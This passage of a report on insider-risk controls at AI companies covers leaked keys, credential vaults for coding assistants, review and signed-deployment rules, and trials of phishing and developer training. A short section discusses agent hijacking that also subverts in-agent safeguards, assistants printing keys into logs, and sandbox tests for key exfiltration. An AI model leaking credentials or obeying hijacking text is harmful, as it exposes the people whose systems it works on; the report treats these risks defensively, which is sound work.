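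Automation does better, although the evidence is again from a vendor. Truffle Security found AWS keys on GitHub roughly four times as likely to be cancelled as those on GitLab or Bitbucket. It credits GitHub's scheme, but users of the three sites may differ in other ways. The company also built a program that scans each upload and cancels any GitHub token in it. In a demonstration this took 12 seconds, which would have left strangers little time to use the token. When the company planted decoy AWS keys, the one on GitHub drew 43 attempts in the first hour, while the GitLab key drew two and the Bitbucket key drew none in 48 hours.

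Issuers sometimes restrict a leaked key without disabling it. AWS had put its quarantine restrictions on 929 of the 7,590 leaked user keys that Truffle Security found still active, but those keys still worked for logging in. For 112 of them, AWS's warning was at least three years old. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) notes that the research does not establish whether attackers used any of the keys.

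Copies of leaked keys also end up in AI training datasets. Truffle Security found 8,482 working AWS keys in public datasets on Hugging Face, mostly in old snapshots of public code repackaged for training. Deleting the original file does not remove those copies, but cancelling the key makes them all useless.

### Keeping keys away from the coding assistant

A scanner that reads repositories will miss a key that a coding assistant prints into a temporary log, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the risks of letting AI write software. The review adds that prompting alone does not reliably change what a model generates, so telling an assistant never to reveal secrets is a weak control. *Agent Authenticator* points out that text that hijacks an agent can also hijack safeguards running inside it.

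A vault keeps the key out of the assistant's reach. The assistant asks for a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and a separate trusted program adds the key when the request leaves for GitHub's address.

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault on 27 September 2026 with 16 checks, all of which gave the results they had written down beforehand. Code in the assistant's sandbox searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and found no key. It then sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive, and no key appeared in the replies. A request to GitHub succeeded, which matters because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have passed the leak tests.

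A second connection, to an economic database at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, failed because the vault put the key in one part of the request and the database expected it in another. No key leaked, and the researchers scored the failure separately from the security checks. But a data scientist on a deadline may well respond to a broken connection by pasting the key into the chat, bypassing the vault.

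Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to score each threat from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too much permission fell only from 20 to 15. An assistant that can't see a key can still use it to delete the customer chats if the key allows deletion.

Sixteen checks, run and reported by the vault's makers, are thin evidence. The checks did not cover redirects, in which a site forwards a request to another address, or an attacker who had taken over the approved service. The vibe-coding review still lists this kind of arrangement as an open research problem. But the idea has support beyond Corvic, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third among AI security priorities.

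### Rules that stop people approving their own changes

The simplest release control is a repository setting that blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. This prevents accidental bypasses, in which an engineer in a hurry releases her own edit.

Whether a rule requiring a second person to approve each code change works depends on its settings. If administrators are exempt, the people with the most power can skip review. If an approval survives later edits, an author can get a harmless version approved and then add unreviewed code. Shared credentials also defeat the rule, because one person can write a change from her own account and approve it from the team's. Coding assistants create a newer gap. When an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, the system may record two participants although only one human looked at it.

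A second person may also approve without reading. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft, reported in 2013 that reviews were less about finding defects than developers expected, and did more to spread knowledge within the team. Adding approvers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reviewer catches a bad prompt edit 60% of the time and a skimming one 10%. Two skimmers working independently would catch it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), far less often than one careful reviewer. Real skimmers probably do worse, since each assumes the other has read it.

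### Deployment only from reviewed and signed sources

Signed deployment prevents staff from running code on the live system without going through the repository. An automated service builds the program from the repository and attaches a signed record of the source and build steps. The live system runs a program only if this record is valid.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google proposed and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains, grades the process of building software. Its first build level requires a record of how the software was built, the second requires a signed record from a hosted build service, and the third adds protections that stop one build from tampering with another or forging its record. A high level shows where a program came from but gives little indication of whether its reviewers were paying attention.

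Google has also described its Binary Authorization for Borg system as a defence against insiders. Before a program starts in Google's data centres, the system checks whether it comes from properly reviewed and authorised code. It does not stop somebody copying documents, so it would not have prevented Linwei Ding's uploads.

The signature check doesn't cover a prompt stored in a settings page, because that prompt never passes through a build. The check would have covered the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt only if xAI's live service had accepted prompts solely from the repository. Fine-tuned models also need signed records of their training data, starting model and code, though these records can't show whether the data was good.

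### Two people for dangerous actions, one in an emergency

Some dangerous actions, such as copying weights out of storage, happen outside the release process. With multi-party approval, the engineer types the command, a colleague sees exactly what it will do, and the system runs it only after the colleague agrees. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for actions including deletions, bulk exports, publication outside the company and changes to permissions. A much longer list would train people to approve requests without checking them.

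Approval works poorly when the requester outranks the approver. A junior engineer is unlikely to refuse a request from her manager at eleven at night. Choosing approvers from another team helps, provided they know enough to understand the command they are approving.

Emergency access lets one person skip the approval. The system should record the reason, alert the rest of the team immediately and close the access after an hour or so. Somebody else should review the change the next working day. Counting emergency releases each month shows whether staff have started to use emergency access routinely.

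A study of technology changes at financial firms during 2019 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, offers some evidence that urgent changes need not be reckless. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, 1.5% of emergency changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones. The FCA suggested that firms may be more alert during emergencies, though emergency fixes may also be smaller. The figures imply that major changes made up about 8% of the total and caused about 19% of incidents, which is a reason to spend review time on them.

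### Do outside approval boards help?

Many large companies send software changes to a board of managers outside the team for approval. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a Google research group that surveys software teams, reports that this formal outside approval slowed delivery. The researchers found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. They found support for one possible explanation, that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are riskier and harder to untangle when they fail.

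Earlier work by the same researchers had a similar result. Their book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the failure rate. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". That conclusion is too strong, because the surveys record what teams say about themselves at one time, and a company may set up an approval board because it has suffered bad failures. Google also sells tools for the automated delivery that DORA recommends.

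Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate survey by the analyst firm, also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and a lower failure rate or better availability. It did link effective change management to better availability, so the problem seems to be sending everything to one board. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA examined, and that some had never rejected one. High approval rates could mean that teams fix their proposals before submitting them, but if a board has never rejected a change, there is little evidence that it would.

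These studies measure outages and failed releases. They include few if any cases of sabotage, or of a biased prompt that works as its author intended, so they provide little evidence about hostile insiders. Requiring a second person still makes sense as a defense against them. DORA itself recommends keeping that requirement through review by a colleague, supported by automated tests, and making the normal process fast enough for emergencies.

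### Three levels of review: a worked example

DORA also warns against treating all changes alike. The table shows one way to sort the changes at a hypothetical company that makes 300 prompt edits, 20 fine-tuned models and one new frontier model a year. All figures in the table are illustrative, and the hours count only people's working time.

| | Level 1: prompt edit | Level 2: fine-tuned model | Level 3: new frontier model |
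| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | Automated tests on saved conversations, then a trial on 1% of users | Level 1 checks, plus a record of where the data came from and a day of attempts to make the model misbehave | Level 2 checks, plus long tests for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in the systems that store the weights |
| Approvals | One colleague who didn't write the edit | Two: a colleague and somebody outside the team | Four: the heads of engineering, security and safety testing, and a named executive |
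| Hours per change | 1 | 24 | 2,000 |
| Time to release | 2 hours | 3 working days | 8 weeks |
| Hours per year | 300 | 480 | 2,000 |

The total is 2,780 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If a cautious security department sent every prompt edit through level 2, the edits alone would take 7,200 hours and the total would rise to 9,680. The longer wait would do more damage than the extra hours, because a product engineer with a one-line fix would face three days instead of two hours and would be tempted to use the emergency route.

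Sorting by type of change is crude, though, because a one-line edit to a chatbot with millions of users can do more harm than a fine-tuned model that ten accountants use. The company could therefore move a prompt edit up to level 2 if it touches politics, medicine, self-harm or the assistant's permission to use other tools. If 30 of the 300 edits moved up, they would take 720 hours and the other 270 would take 270 hours, bringing the yearly total to 3,470 hours. That is 25% more than the basic scheme and about a third of the time needed to check everything at level 2.

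Staff in a hurry will try to get their changes assigned the lowest level, so the person making a change shouldn't choose its level. The deployment system can set a minimum level based on the files that changed, and a reviewer can raise it but not lower it. At level 3, the heads of security and safety testing each need the power to stop a release alone, because if the executive can outvote them, only the executive's approval counts among the four.

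## Does security training change what staff do?

Technical controls leave some decisions to staff, such as whether to trust an email that asks them to log in, and companies mostly use training to prepare them. Training clearly improves what people know, but in large trials it changes what they do only a little. Hardly anyone has measured whether it prevents real breaches.

Nearly all the good trials of security training concern phishing, in which an attacker's message leads someone to a harmful file or a fake login page. Phishing is one way an employee becomes a deceived insider. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that attackers known as Scattered Spider compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations in 2022 and 2023.

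### Four things a study can measure

Suppose the company behind the customer-support assistant puts its staff through an hour's course on phishing. Researchers could check the result in four ways:

- Knowledge: they give staff a quiz on the signs of a fake email.
- Intention: they ask staff whether they would report a suspicious message.
- Behaviour in a test: they send a harmless fake phishing email and record who clicks, who types in a password and who reports it.
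- Real incidents: they count the logins that attackers steal over the next year or two.

Better knowledge often doesn't change attitudes, and better intentions often don't change behavior. A data scientist may know the signs of a fake email and still think that catching them is the IT department's job. She may intend to check every link when a questionnaire has her thinking about security, but forget when she opens an email between two meetings. Bullée (2017), in *Social Engineering*, reported that 59% of participants in an office handed their keys to a stranger, which most people would presumably say they would never do.

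Even if training changes how staff respond to test emails, it may not reduce breaches. The company chooses how hard the test emails are to spot, and it usually lets them past its own filters. Whether a real click does damage also depends on the filters, the login method and how fast somebody raises the alarm. Breaches are rare enough that a company with a few hundred staff could train them very well and see no difference in the number for years.

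There is little evidence on whether training reduces real incidents. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This is only a correlation, and organisations that do more training probably also spend more on filters and security engineers.

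### The large phishing trials

The trial that Ho and colleagues analysed is probably the most informative. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four groups, the link led to a training page, which offered either plain text or interactive questions, and either general advice or advice about that email. Researchers call this embedded training because people receive it immediately after making the mistake.

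Trained staff clicked on phishing emails less often than untrained staff, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because staff barely looked at the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the cause, because people seeing the page again were as likely to finish it as people seeing it for the first time.

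UC San Diego Health also requires a yearly security course, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently staff had taken the course and whether they clicked. Staff who had finished it in the past month did about as well as staff who were overdue. This is weaker evidence than the trial because every employee has to take the course, so there was no untrained group. The results would also look like this if the course had a permanent benefit, but that seems unlikely because knowledge from such courses fades.

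An earlier trial found that training made employees click on more phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email, for instance by entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. A possible explanation is that the page reassured people. In the researchers' questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, but the same research group later interviewed 25 employees in another trial, and some had made this mistake.

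Rozema and Davis randomly assigned staff at an American financial technology company to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 people who finished then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither kind of training made a significant difference to clicks or reports. The click rate did rise significantly with the difficulty of the email, from 7.0% for easy ones to 15.0% for hard ones.

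| Trial | Staff | Trained staff who clicked | Untrained staff who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 10.5% | 9.8% |

The percentages for Ho and Lain come from simple arithmetic on the published results, averaged over all the emails in each trial. Rates can't be compared between rows because each company sent different emails.

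Rozema and Davis's title says that training still does not work, which is a stronger claim than their result supports. The company needed nearly everyone to take the course for legal reasons, so the untrained group had only 462 people. Chance could move that group's click rate by almost three percentage points either way. A trial that sends one email per person needs roughly 4,500 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 8.3%. Their trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

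All three trials are consistent with training having a small effect that sometimes disappears and may reverse if the training page is badly understood. None took place at an AI company, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies full of specialised IT workers. In their trial, office staff who used computers every day reported 22% of the fake emails they received, while the other groups reported 10% or less.

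### A lesson or a reminder?

When training helps, the lesson itself may not be the reason. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* by sending three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 staff of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered their login details saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning saying that they had failed a test and that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

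Among people who fell for at least one phishing email, 15.0% of those who received neither the training page nor the warning email clicked on all three. This fell to 12.6% for those who saw the training page and 6.6% for those who got only the warning email. The training page did not significantly reduce clicks, though it did reduce how often people typed in their details. The warning email reduced both. Interviewees mostly found the training told them nothing new, and the researchers conclude that staff need reminders to pay attention more than they need teaching.

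This reading is plausible, but the warning email also went to the employee's manager, so some people may have been responding to embarrassment. The groups were also small. The largest gap between the training page and no follow-up was 0.7% against 7.9% of people entering their details all three times, or about one person against ten. The trial ended after a few weeks, so it doesn't show how long either effect lasts. Lain and colleagues also tried forcing the worst performers to complete the training and giving a box of chocolates to people who reported emails, but neither helped measurably.

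*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat clicking in 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so this was not a randomised trial. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

The researchers used statistical adjustments to separate the part of that gap caused by the click and its training page from the part caused by lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and seeing the page *raised* the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and they attribute most repeat clicking to the lasting differences. That conclusion seems to depend on the lower estimate, because 7.1 points would be about two-thirds of the raw gap. With either estimate,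 another training page is unlikely to help a habitual clicker, who would be better protected by a hardware key.

Hydari and colleagues also found that pages explaining how emails play on emotion, or urging people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the tendency to click again, so page design may matter a good deal. But each campaign had its own email and its own page, and 17 campaigns are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

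### Why pooled studies look better

A meta-analysis by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) averaged the results of 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found an overall effect of d = 0.75, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores between people. At 0.75, the average trained person would do better than about 77% of untrained people, a much larger benefit than the one found at UC San Diego Health.

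The average combines a large effect on knowledge and attitudes (d = 1.02) with a smaller one on behaviour (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80). Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour" without changing the behaviour itself. The interval doesn't establish that behaviour is unchanged, though, because it includes both no effect and quite a large one.

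Many of the studies had no control group. An earlier review by the same researchers, *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, covered 142 papers and found mostly positive results, but most of the studies only tested people before and after training, often with small samples and without employees. Such comparisons can be misleading if the test emails differ in difficulty, as the ones at UC San Diego Health did. A company could send the vacation-policy email in January, train everyone in February and send the Outlook password email in March. Its click rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

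Small studies also exaggerate effects. A study with 40 participants can detect only a large effect, so the small studies that report success tend to be those where the effect was large or looked large by chance. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists experiments with 36, 40, 63 and 101 people. In one, a game helped participants spot fake websites, but an industry training text did not. In another, a training video made no difference. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether one method works better than another or the difference is due to chance.

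Researchers also tend to test people soon after the training. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores rise straight after a course but return to their old level within four or five months, and one study found that the gain was gone in a month. Laboratory volunteers also pay more attention to the training than employees do at work. Participants in one early experiment spent 15 minutes on it, whereas a hospital employee who has just clicked on a fake parking ticket closes the page and goes back to work.

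Bullee and Junger (2020) carried out a separate meta-analysis of defences against manipulation, *How effective are social engineering interventions?* They asked which forms of intervention work, as well as whether interventions work on average. The first question is more useful to a company, because an average that combines a short video with an intensive course doesn't show how well either one works.

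Leiden Security and Global Affairs' meta-analysis, *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, also doesn't include the trials by Ho and by Rozema and Davis, because its last search for studies was in August 2023. Those trials are among the largest and would probably lower its estimate for behaviour.

### What defenders of training reply

UC San Diego Health bought its training pages from Proofpoint, a security company, and adapted some of them. Proofpoint replied that the results were unsurprising given research on how people learn. The company has an obvious interest in blaming how its customers use training, but it has a point, because a page that people close after a few seconds barely tests whether teaching works.

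The best evidence for that view comes from the trial itself. Among staff assigned to interactive pages, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had completed none. This difference may reflect self-selection, since careful people may be more likely both to finish their training and to avoid suspicious links.

Ho and colleagues checked this by looking at the plain-text pages. If carefulness explained everything, people who finished those pages should also have clicked less. Instead, each additional text page completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking. The researchers take this as some evidence that interactive training teaches something, but accept that self-selection could still explain the result.

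The check is clever but not conclusive. Staff were randomly assigned to a text page or an interactive one, but they chose whether to finish it. Finishing a text page meant scrolling down and pressing a button, while finishing an interactive one meant answering every question, and a smaller share of staff did so. Those who finished the interactive page may therefore have been more careful than those who finished the text page.

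Comparing everyone assigned to each kind of page avoids self-selection, and it shows almost no difference between the groups. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12% of each of the four groups clicked. Training could still help those who finish it. If only a fifth of staff finish and finishing lowers their clicks by a fifth, clicks across the whole group fall by only about 4%, which is too little to detect. A trial that randomly required some people to finish interactive training would be a better test. The Swiss company's compulsory training is a discouraging precedent, though it involved only people who had already failed twice.

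The second reply is that training teaches people to report phishing, which matters more than not clicking. Fast reports are useful. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of an email's delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if attackers sent a phishing email to 100 people at a company of 1,000, somebody would very probably report the email within five minutes. A security team could then delete it from the other inboxes.

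There is less evidence that training produces those reports. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an early poster by Rozema and Davis, announced that interactive training had raised reporting by 37%. The study then had about 4,000 participants, according to the poster's abstract. In the full data, 9.9% of the interactive training group reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, a relative gain of 11% that chance could easily explain.

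Feedback may change what staff do more than lessons do. In the 2021 trial, people who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some people in the other group had only ever reported harmless emails. But thanking someone for a report takes a few seconds, so a company loses little by trying it.

The third reply is that clicks on simulated emails are a poor measure, and the defenders are largely right. A company that wants a low click rate can send emails that are easy to recognize as phishing. Some recorded clicks come from security software that opens links to check them, and Ho's team had to remove visits from Microsoft's systems. A curious employee may also open a link and close the page, which is much less serious than entering a password. In the Swiss trial of 2024, the training page reduced password entry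 but not clicks. Trials that count only clicks, including the one at UC San Diego Health, may therefore miss some of the benefit. The same problems undermine the falling click rates that vendors use to sell training.

Training may also help some staff more than others. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) describes a long study of a European holding company, in which new employees made a large share of the mistakes until they finished their compulsory modules. New employees are also learning what the company's normal emails look like, so they might have improved without the training. It would still be sensible to train them in their first week, before they have access to much.

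### One click in a team of 20

An attacker who wants a way into an AI team often needs only one person to make a mistake. Suppose each of 20 people has a 10% chance of clicking on a phishing email, and that they decide independently. The arithmetic is the same as for copies of a shared key, so the chance of at least one click is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.878, or about 88%.

If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points to 8.3%, as at UC San Diego Health, the team's chance becomes:

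1 − 0.917²⁰ ≈ 0.823, or about 82%.

| Team size | At least one click, untrained | At least one click, trained | Expected clicks, untrained | Expected clicks, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 82% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | 8.3 |

The expected number of clicks falls by 17% at every team size. This is worth having if each stolen account adds to the damage, as it might when criminals want as many passwords as possible. If one login is enough to copy the team's training data, the benefit shrinks as the team grows.

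Even if the 19% reduction from completed interactive training were entirely real and every member of the team finished the course, each person's 10% chance of clicking would fall only to about 8.2%, which again gives the team roughly an 82% chance of at least one click. To lower the team's chance to 50%, each person's click rate would have to fall to about 3.4%. To lower it to 10%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

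The assumption that the 20 people click independently is weak, as it was for the copies of a key, because an email about the team's own project may fool most of them. If all 20 always acted alike, the chance of at least one click would be 10% without training and 8.3% with it.

Warnings on the emails worked far better than lessons. In the 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues had the company place a short notice above some of the simulated emails, warning that the message looked suspicious. Staff who saw the notice clicked 64% less often than those who didn't. A cut of that size would take the 10% click rate to 3.6% and the team's chance of at least one click to about 52%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the company put the notices only on its test emails, so staff could learn that a notice meant a fake. In daily use, a filter would also flag some genuine emails and miss some dangerous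 ones.

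## Does training written for developers and data scientists work better?

Role-specific security training, which is built around the tasks and tools of one job, probably teaches staff more of what they need than a general course does. It is much less certain that it also makes them leak fewer keys or skip fewer reviews. The best-known studies of security training for software developers mostly lack an untrained comparison group, and they recruited programmers and students, not data scientists.

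A general course on passwords and phishing won't teach a data scientist that her notebook may still contain a key after she deletes it. A course about notebooks would, and it could leave out material irrelevant to her work. Neither course can shorten a two-day wait for access, which may lead her to use a colleague's credentials.

### What the guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on security training for federal agencies and other organisations. Its current guide, *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), divides staff into three overlapping groups. Everybody takes the general course, people with privileged accounts get additional training, and people with significant security responsibilities get role-based training suited to their work.

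Merritt and colleagues list security chiefs, privacy officers, security managers, analysts and incident responders as the typical recipients of role-based training. The list doesn't include data scientists who can overwrite model weights, though they would probably count as privileged account holders. An AI company that copied the list would train its security department but miss many of the people with privileged access.

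NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) includes data science among the roles that need security responsibilities, and recommends role-based training on threats to AI models and ways to reduce them. NIST gives this task its highest priority but describes the training's content in one sentence. The document doesn't cover deploying or operating AI systems, so it doesn't address edits to a live chatbot's prompt.

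NIST also runs the NICE framework, a catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills that security jobs require. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements under the heading of AI security. The statements are for learners in general, and NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes them as broad and basic. NIST plans to add AI content to particular job roles as well.

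This guidance cites little or no evidence that role-specific training works. Merritt and colleagues list 18 references, including laws, standards, a textbook on evaluating training and NIST's own research on how federal agencies run their programmes. None is a trial of training's effects. The sources NIST names for its AI security statements are other frameworks and education programmes. Expert agreement is a reasonable basis for deciding what to teach, but it can't show that training changes how people behave.

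Merritt and colleagues do recommend that organisations evaluate the training themselves by measuring four things: whether learners liked the course, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. For behaviour, they suggest asking learners, colleagues and supervisors three to six months later. For results, their example is a team whose time to fix a known flaw fell from 72 hours before the course to 48 hours after it. They acknowledge that something else might have caused such a change, but don't suggest the simplest remedy, which is to train half the teams first and compare them with the rest.

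### A course for one data scientist

None of these documents contains a syllabus that a data scientist could follow. A useful course could include an exercise for each of her ordinary tasks, done in the company's own tools with fake keys and harmless files.

The training could begin with a notebook from which someone has already deleted a key. The trainee finds the key in the saved output, then in the repository's history, and practises revoking it before cleaning up the file, because cleaning up the file doesn't stop the key from working. The exercise should prevent leaks like the LangChain keys that Wiz found in notebooks, and shorten those that still happen.

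Next she loads a model file from a stranger. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which can hold code as well as numbers, and the computer may run that code while it loads the file. A hostile file could copy the access tokens on her laptop before she uses the model. The practice file only prints the name of a fake token. She then loads the same model in safetensors, a format that holds the numbers without any code.

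Newer versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, block most such instructions by default. But if an old file won't load, she can switch the protection off, and she may well do so on a deadline. Telling her to inspect the file first would be poor advice, because NIST warns that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Checking who published the file and refusing the risky format are easier habits to keep.

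For training data, the exercise gives her two versions of the refund conversations, one with 500 rows that nobody approved. Instead of reading a sample, she compares the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one her team recorded. A mismatch shows that the file has changed but not whether the change is bad, so she has to find out who added the rows and get a colleague to approve them. This should stop the nightly job from training on data that no one has reviewed.

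Limiting access is easier to teach through practice than through explanation. In the exercise, a trainee creates a key that can only read one folder and expires at the end of the day, then tries to delete a file with it, and passes if the deletion fails. This should reduce the number of keys with full administrator rights, but only if a narrow key takes about as long to create as a broad one.

She also submits the prompt change about the refund form for review, and the tests catch its mistake about prices. The exercise covers who approves such changes, which ones need more checks, and how the emergency route works. It could prevent an edit like the one to Grok in February 2025, if the employee who made it didn't know to ask for approval. It would do much less to stop an employee who knowingly bypasses review.

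Finally, she reports a pretend leak to the real security team, saying which key it was, where it went and when. Somebody replies to thank her. Merritt and colleagues recommend celebrating staff who do well and not penalising those who fall behind. If a manager later punishes someone for an honest report, the lesson will do more harm than good, because staff will have learned that the company doesn't mean what it says about reporting.

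The six exercises might take two hours. Their main drawback is that they need frequent updates, because each one depends on tools that AI teams often replace. A lesson about an experiment tracker the team no longer uses is hardly better than a general course.

### Workshops that gave developers a say

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, started from the idea that developers often lack time for security rather than interest in it. Whoever sets their priorities, usually a product manager, decides whether they can spend a week on a security fix. The researchers therefore designed workshops to help developers find the most important security problems and argue for fixing them.

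The three workshops take about five hours in total. Developers first play a game as product managers, choosing which security improvements to buy and learning which attacks succeed anyway. Stopping every attack is almost impossible. They then list threats to their own project by answering the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" and vote on which are most likely and most harmful. In the last workshop, they work out how to present each fix as a benefit to the business.

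Weir and colleagues tried this with 88 developers in eight organisations of 20 to 6,000 staff. They interviewed some participants beforehand and again about three months later. They used the interviews to score each group from 0, for never mentioning an activity, to 4, for doing it on every new project.

Four of the eight groups became notably better at involving product managers in security decisions, and two more improved somewhat. Four groups also became much better at assessing threats. One web company, which had left the cost of security work out of its prices, began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of security. Groups with little security experience improved the most. The four groups whose line managers led the workshops improved by an average of 3.0 points on both measures, compared with 0.5 for the two groups that developers led.

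The line-manager result fits the idea that staff need permission as much as knowledge. But the comparison covers only six groups, and the managers may have been better at running a meeting.

The study's larger weakness is that every group took the workshops, so nobody knows how much would have changed without them. The researchers recruited the organisations through contacts and conferences, attended the workshops and held monthly follow-up calls. The calls probably reminded people to do what they had promised. The two researchers who scored the interviews also struggled to agree. Their first scores, for a wider set of activities, had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. After discussing their differences and scoring the interviews again, they reached 0.80 for the two activities reported here. The researchers did not measure whether the software became safer.

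Weir and colleagues also review earlier attempts that went badly even though the training used real examples from people's own work. In 2016 Türpe and colleagues studied 37 members of a large project who had one session with specialists testing their software for flaws, followed by a workshop. This achieved little, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. In 2017 Poller and colleagues described an attempt to teach developers about security problems in their own product, which failed because the pressure to add features left them no attention for it.

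### Secure-coding games

Tiago Gasiba and colleagues developed CyberSecurity Challenges, "capture the flag" games in which software developers in industry solve security puzzles to earn points. Their 2021 paper, *On the Requirements for Serious Games geared towards Software Developers*, acknowledges feedback from security experts at the German engineering company Siemens.

These games are attractive because a developer has to work with the flaw instead of reading about it. But *Raising Secure Coding Awareness for Software Developers in the Industry* (2021) presents their benefit to industrial developers as a hypothesis. It supports the hypothesis with studies of other audiences and with two general findings, that players usually enjoy these games and that happy developers write better code. Enjoyment may well get people to finish a course, which many staff at UC San Diego Health didn't do,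 but that doesn't show that developers who enjoy a game will keep keys out of their notebooks.

The definition of success also matters. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) adopts a definition of security awareness that covers knowing about flaws, knowing the defences, and "behaviour", which means the knowledge and intention to write secure code. A player could therefore score well on "behaviour" without writing more secure code. According to *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021), there were very few empirical results on how far developers follow secure coding guidelines. To test the games properly, researchers would have to compare the code that players and non-players write in the months afterwards.

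### What trained programmers still get wrong

In the Build It, Break It, Fix It contest, teams write a program that has to protect data and then attack one another's programs. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, spent six months analysing 94 entries and found 182 different security flaws.

Participants averaged 8.9 years of software development experience, and about three-quarters of the teams entered as the final project of a series of online courses. USENIX's *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020) adds that many had just finished 24 weeks of instruction that included secure coding and cryptography.

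The contest had no comparable group of untrained teams, which might have done worse, so it can't show that the courses failed. But even after months of teaching, and with a diploma or a $4,000 first prize as an incentive, the teams' work still had plenty of flaws. A two-hour course for data scientists is unlikely to do better.

The types of mistake are more useful for designing a course. In 78% of projects, at least one flaw came from misunderstanding a security concept, while only 21% contained a simple slip in an otherwise correct approach. In 45% of projects, the team missed a less obvious requirement. Some teams encrypted their data, which kept an attacker from reading it but not from altering it. Other teams exploited 97% of the slips but only 71% of the misunderstandings, so the misunderstandings were also harder to find.

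For an AI team, this suggests using training time to cover unintuitive risks, such as model files that run code and notebooks that keep old output. Most data scientists already know not to publish a password. Someone who does so in a hurry has probably made a slip, and software that scans uploads is better suited than training to catch it.

Two features of the contest limit the comparison. Teams had just under two weeks to build a small program from scratch, whereas most staff change existing software. They also knew that other teams would attack their work, which makes people more careful than usual. Votipka and colleagues acknowledge both points.

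### A course, or a warning at the moment of the mistake?

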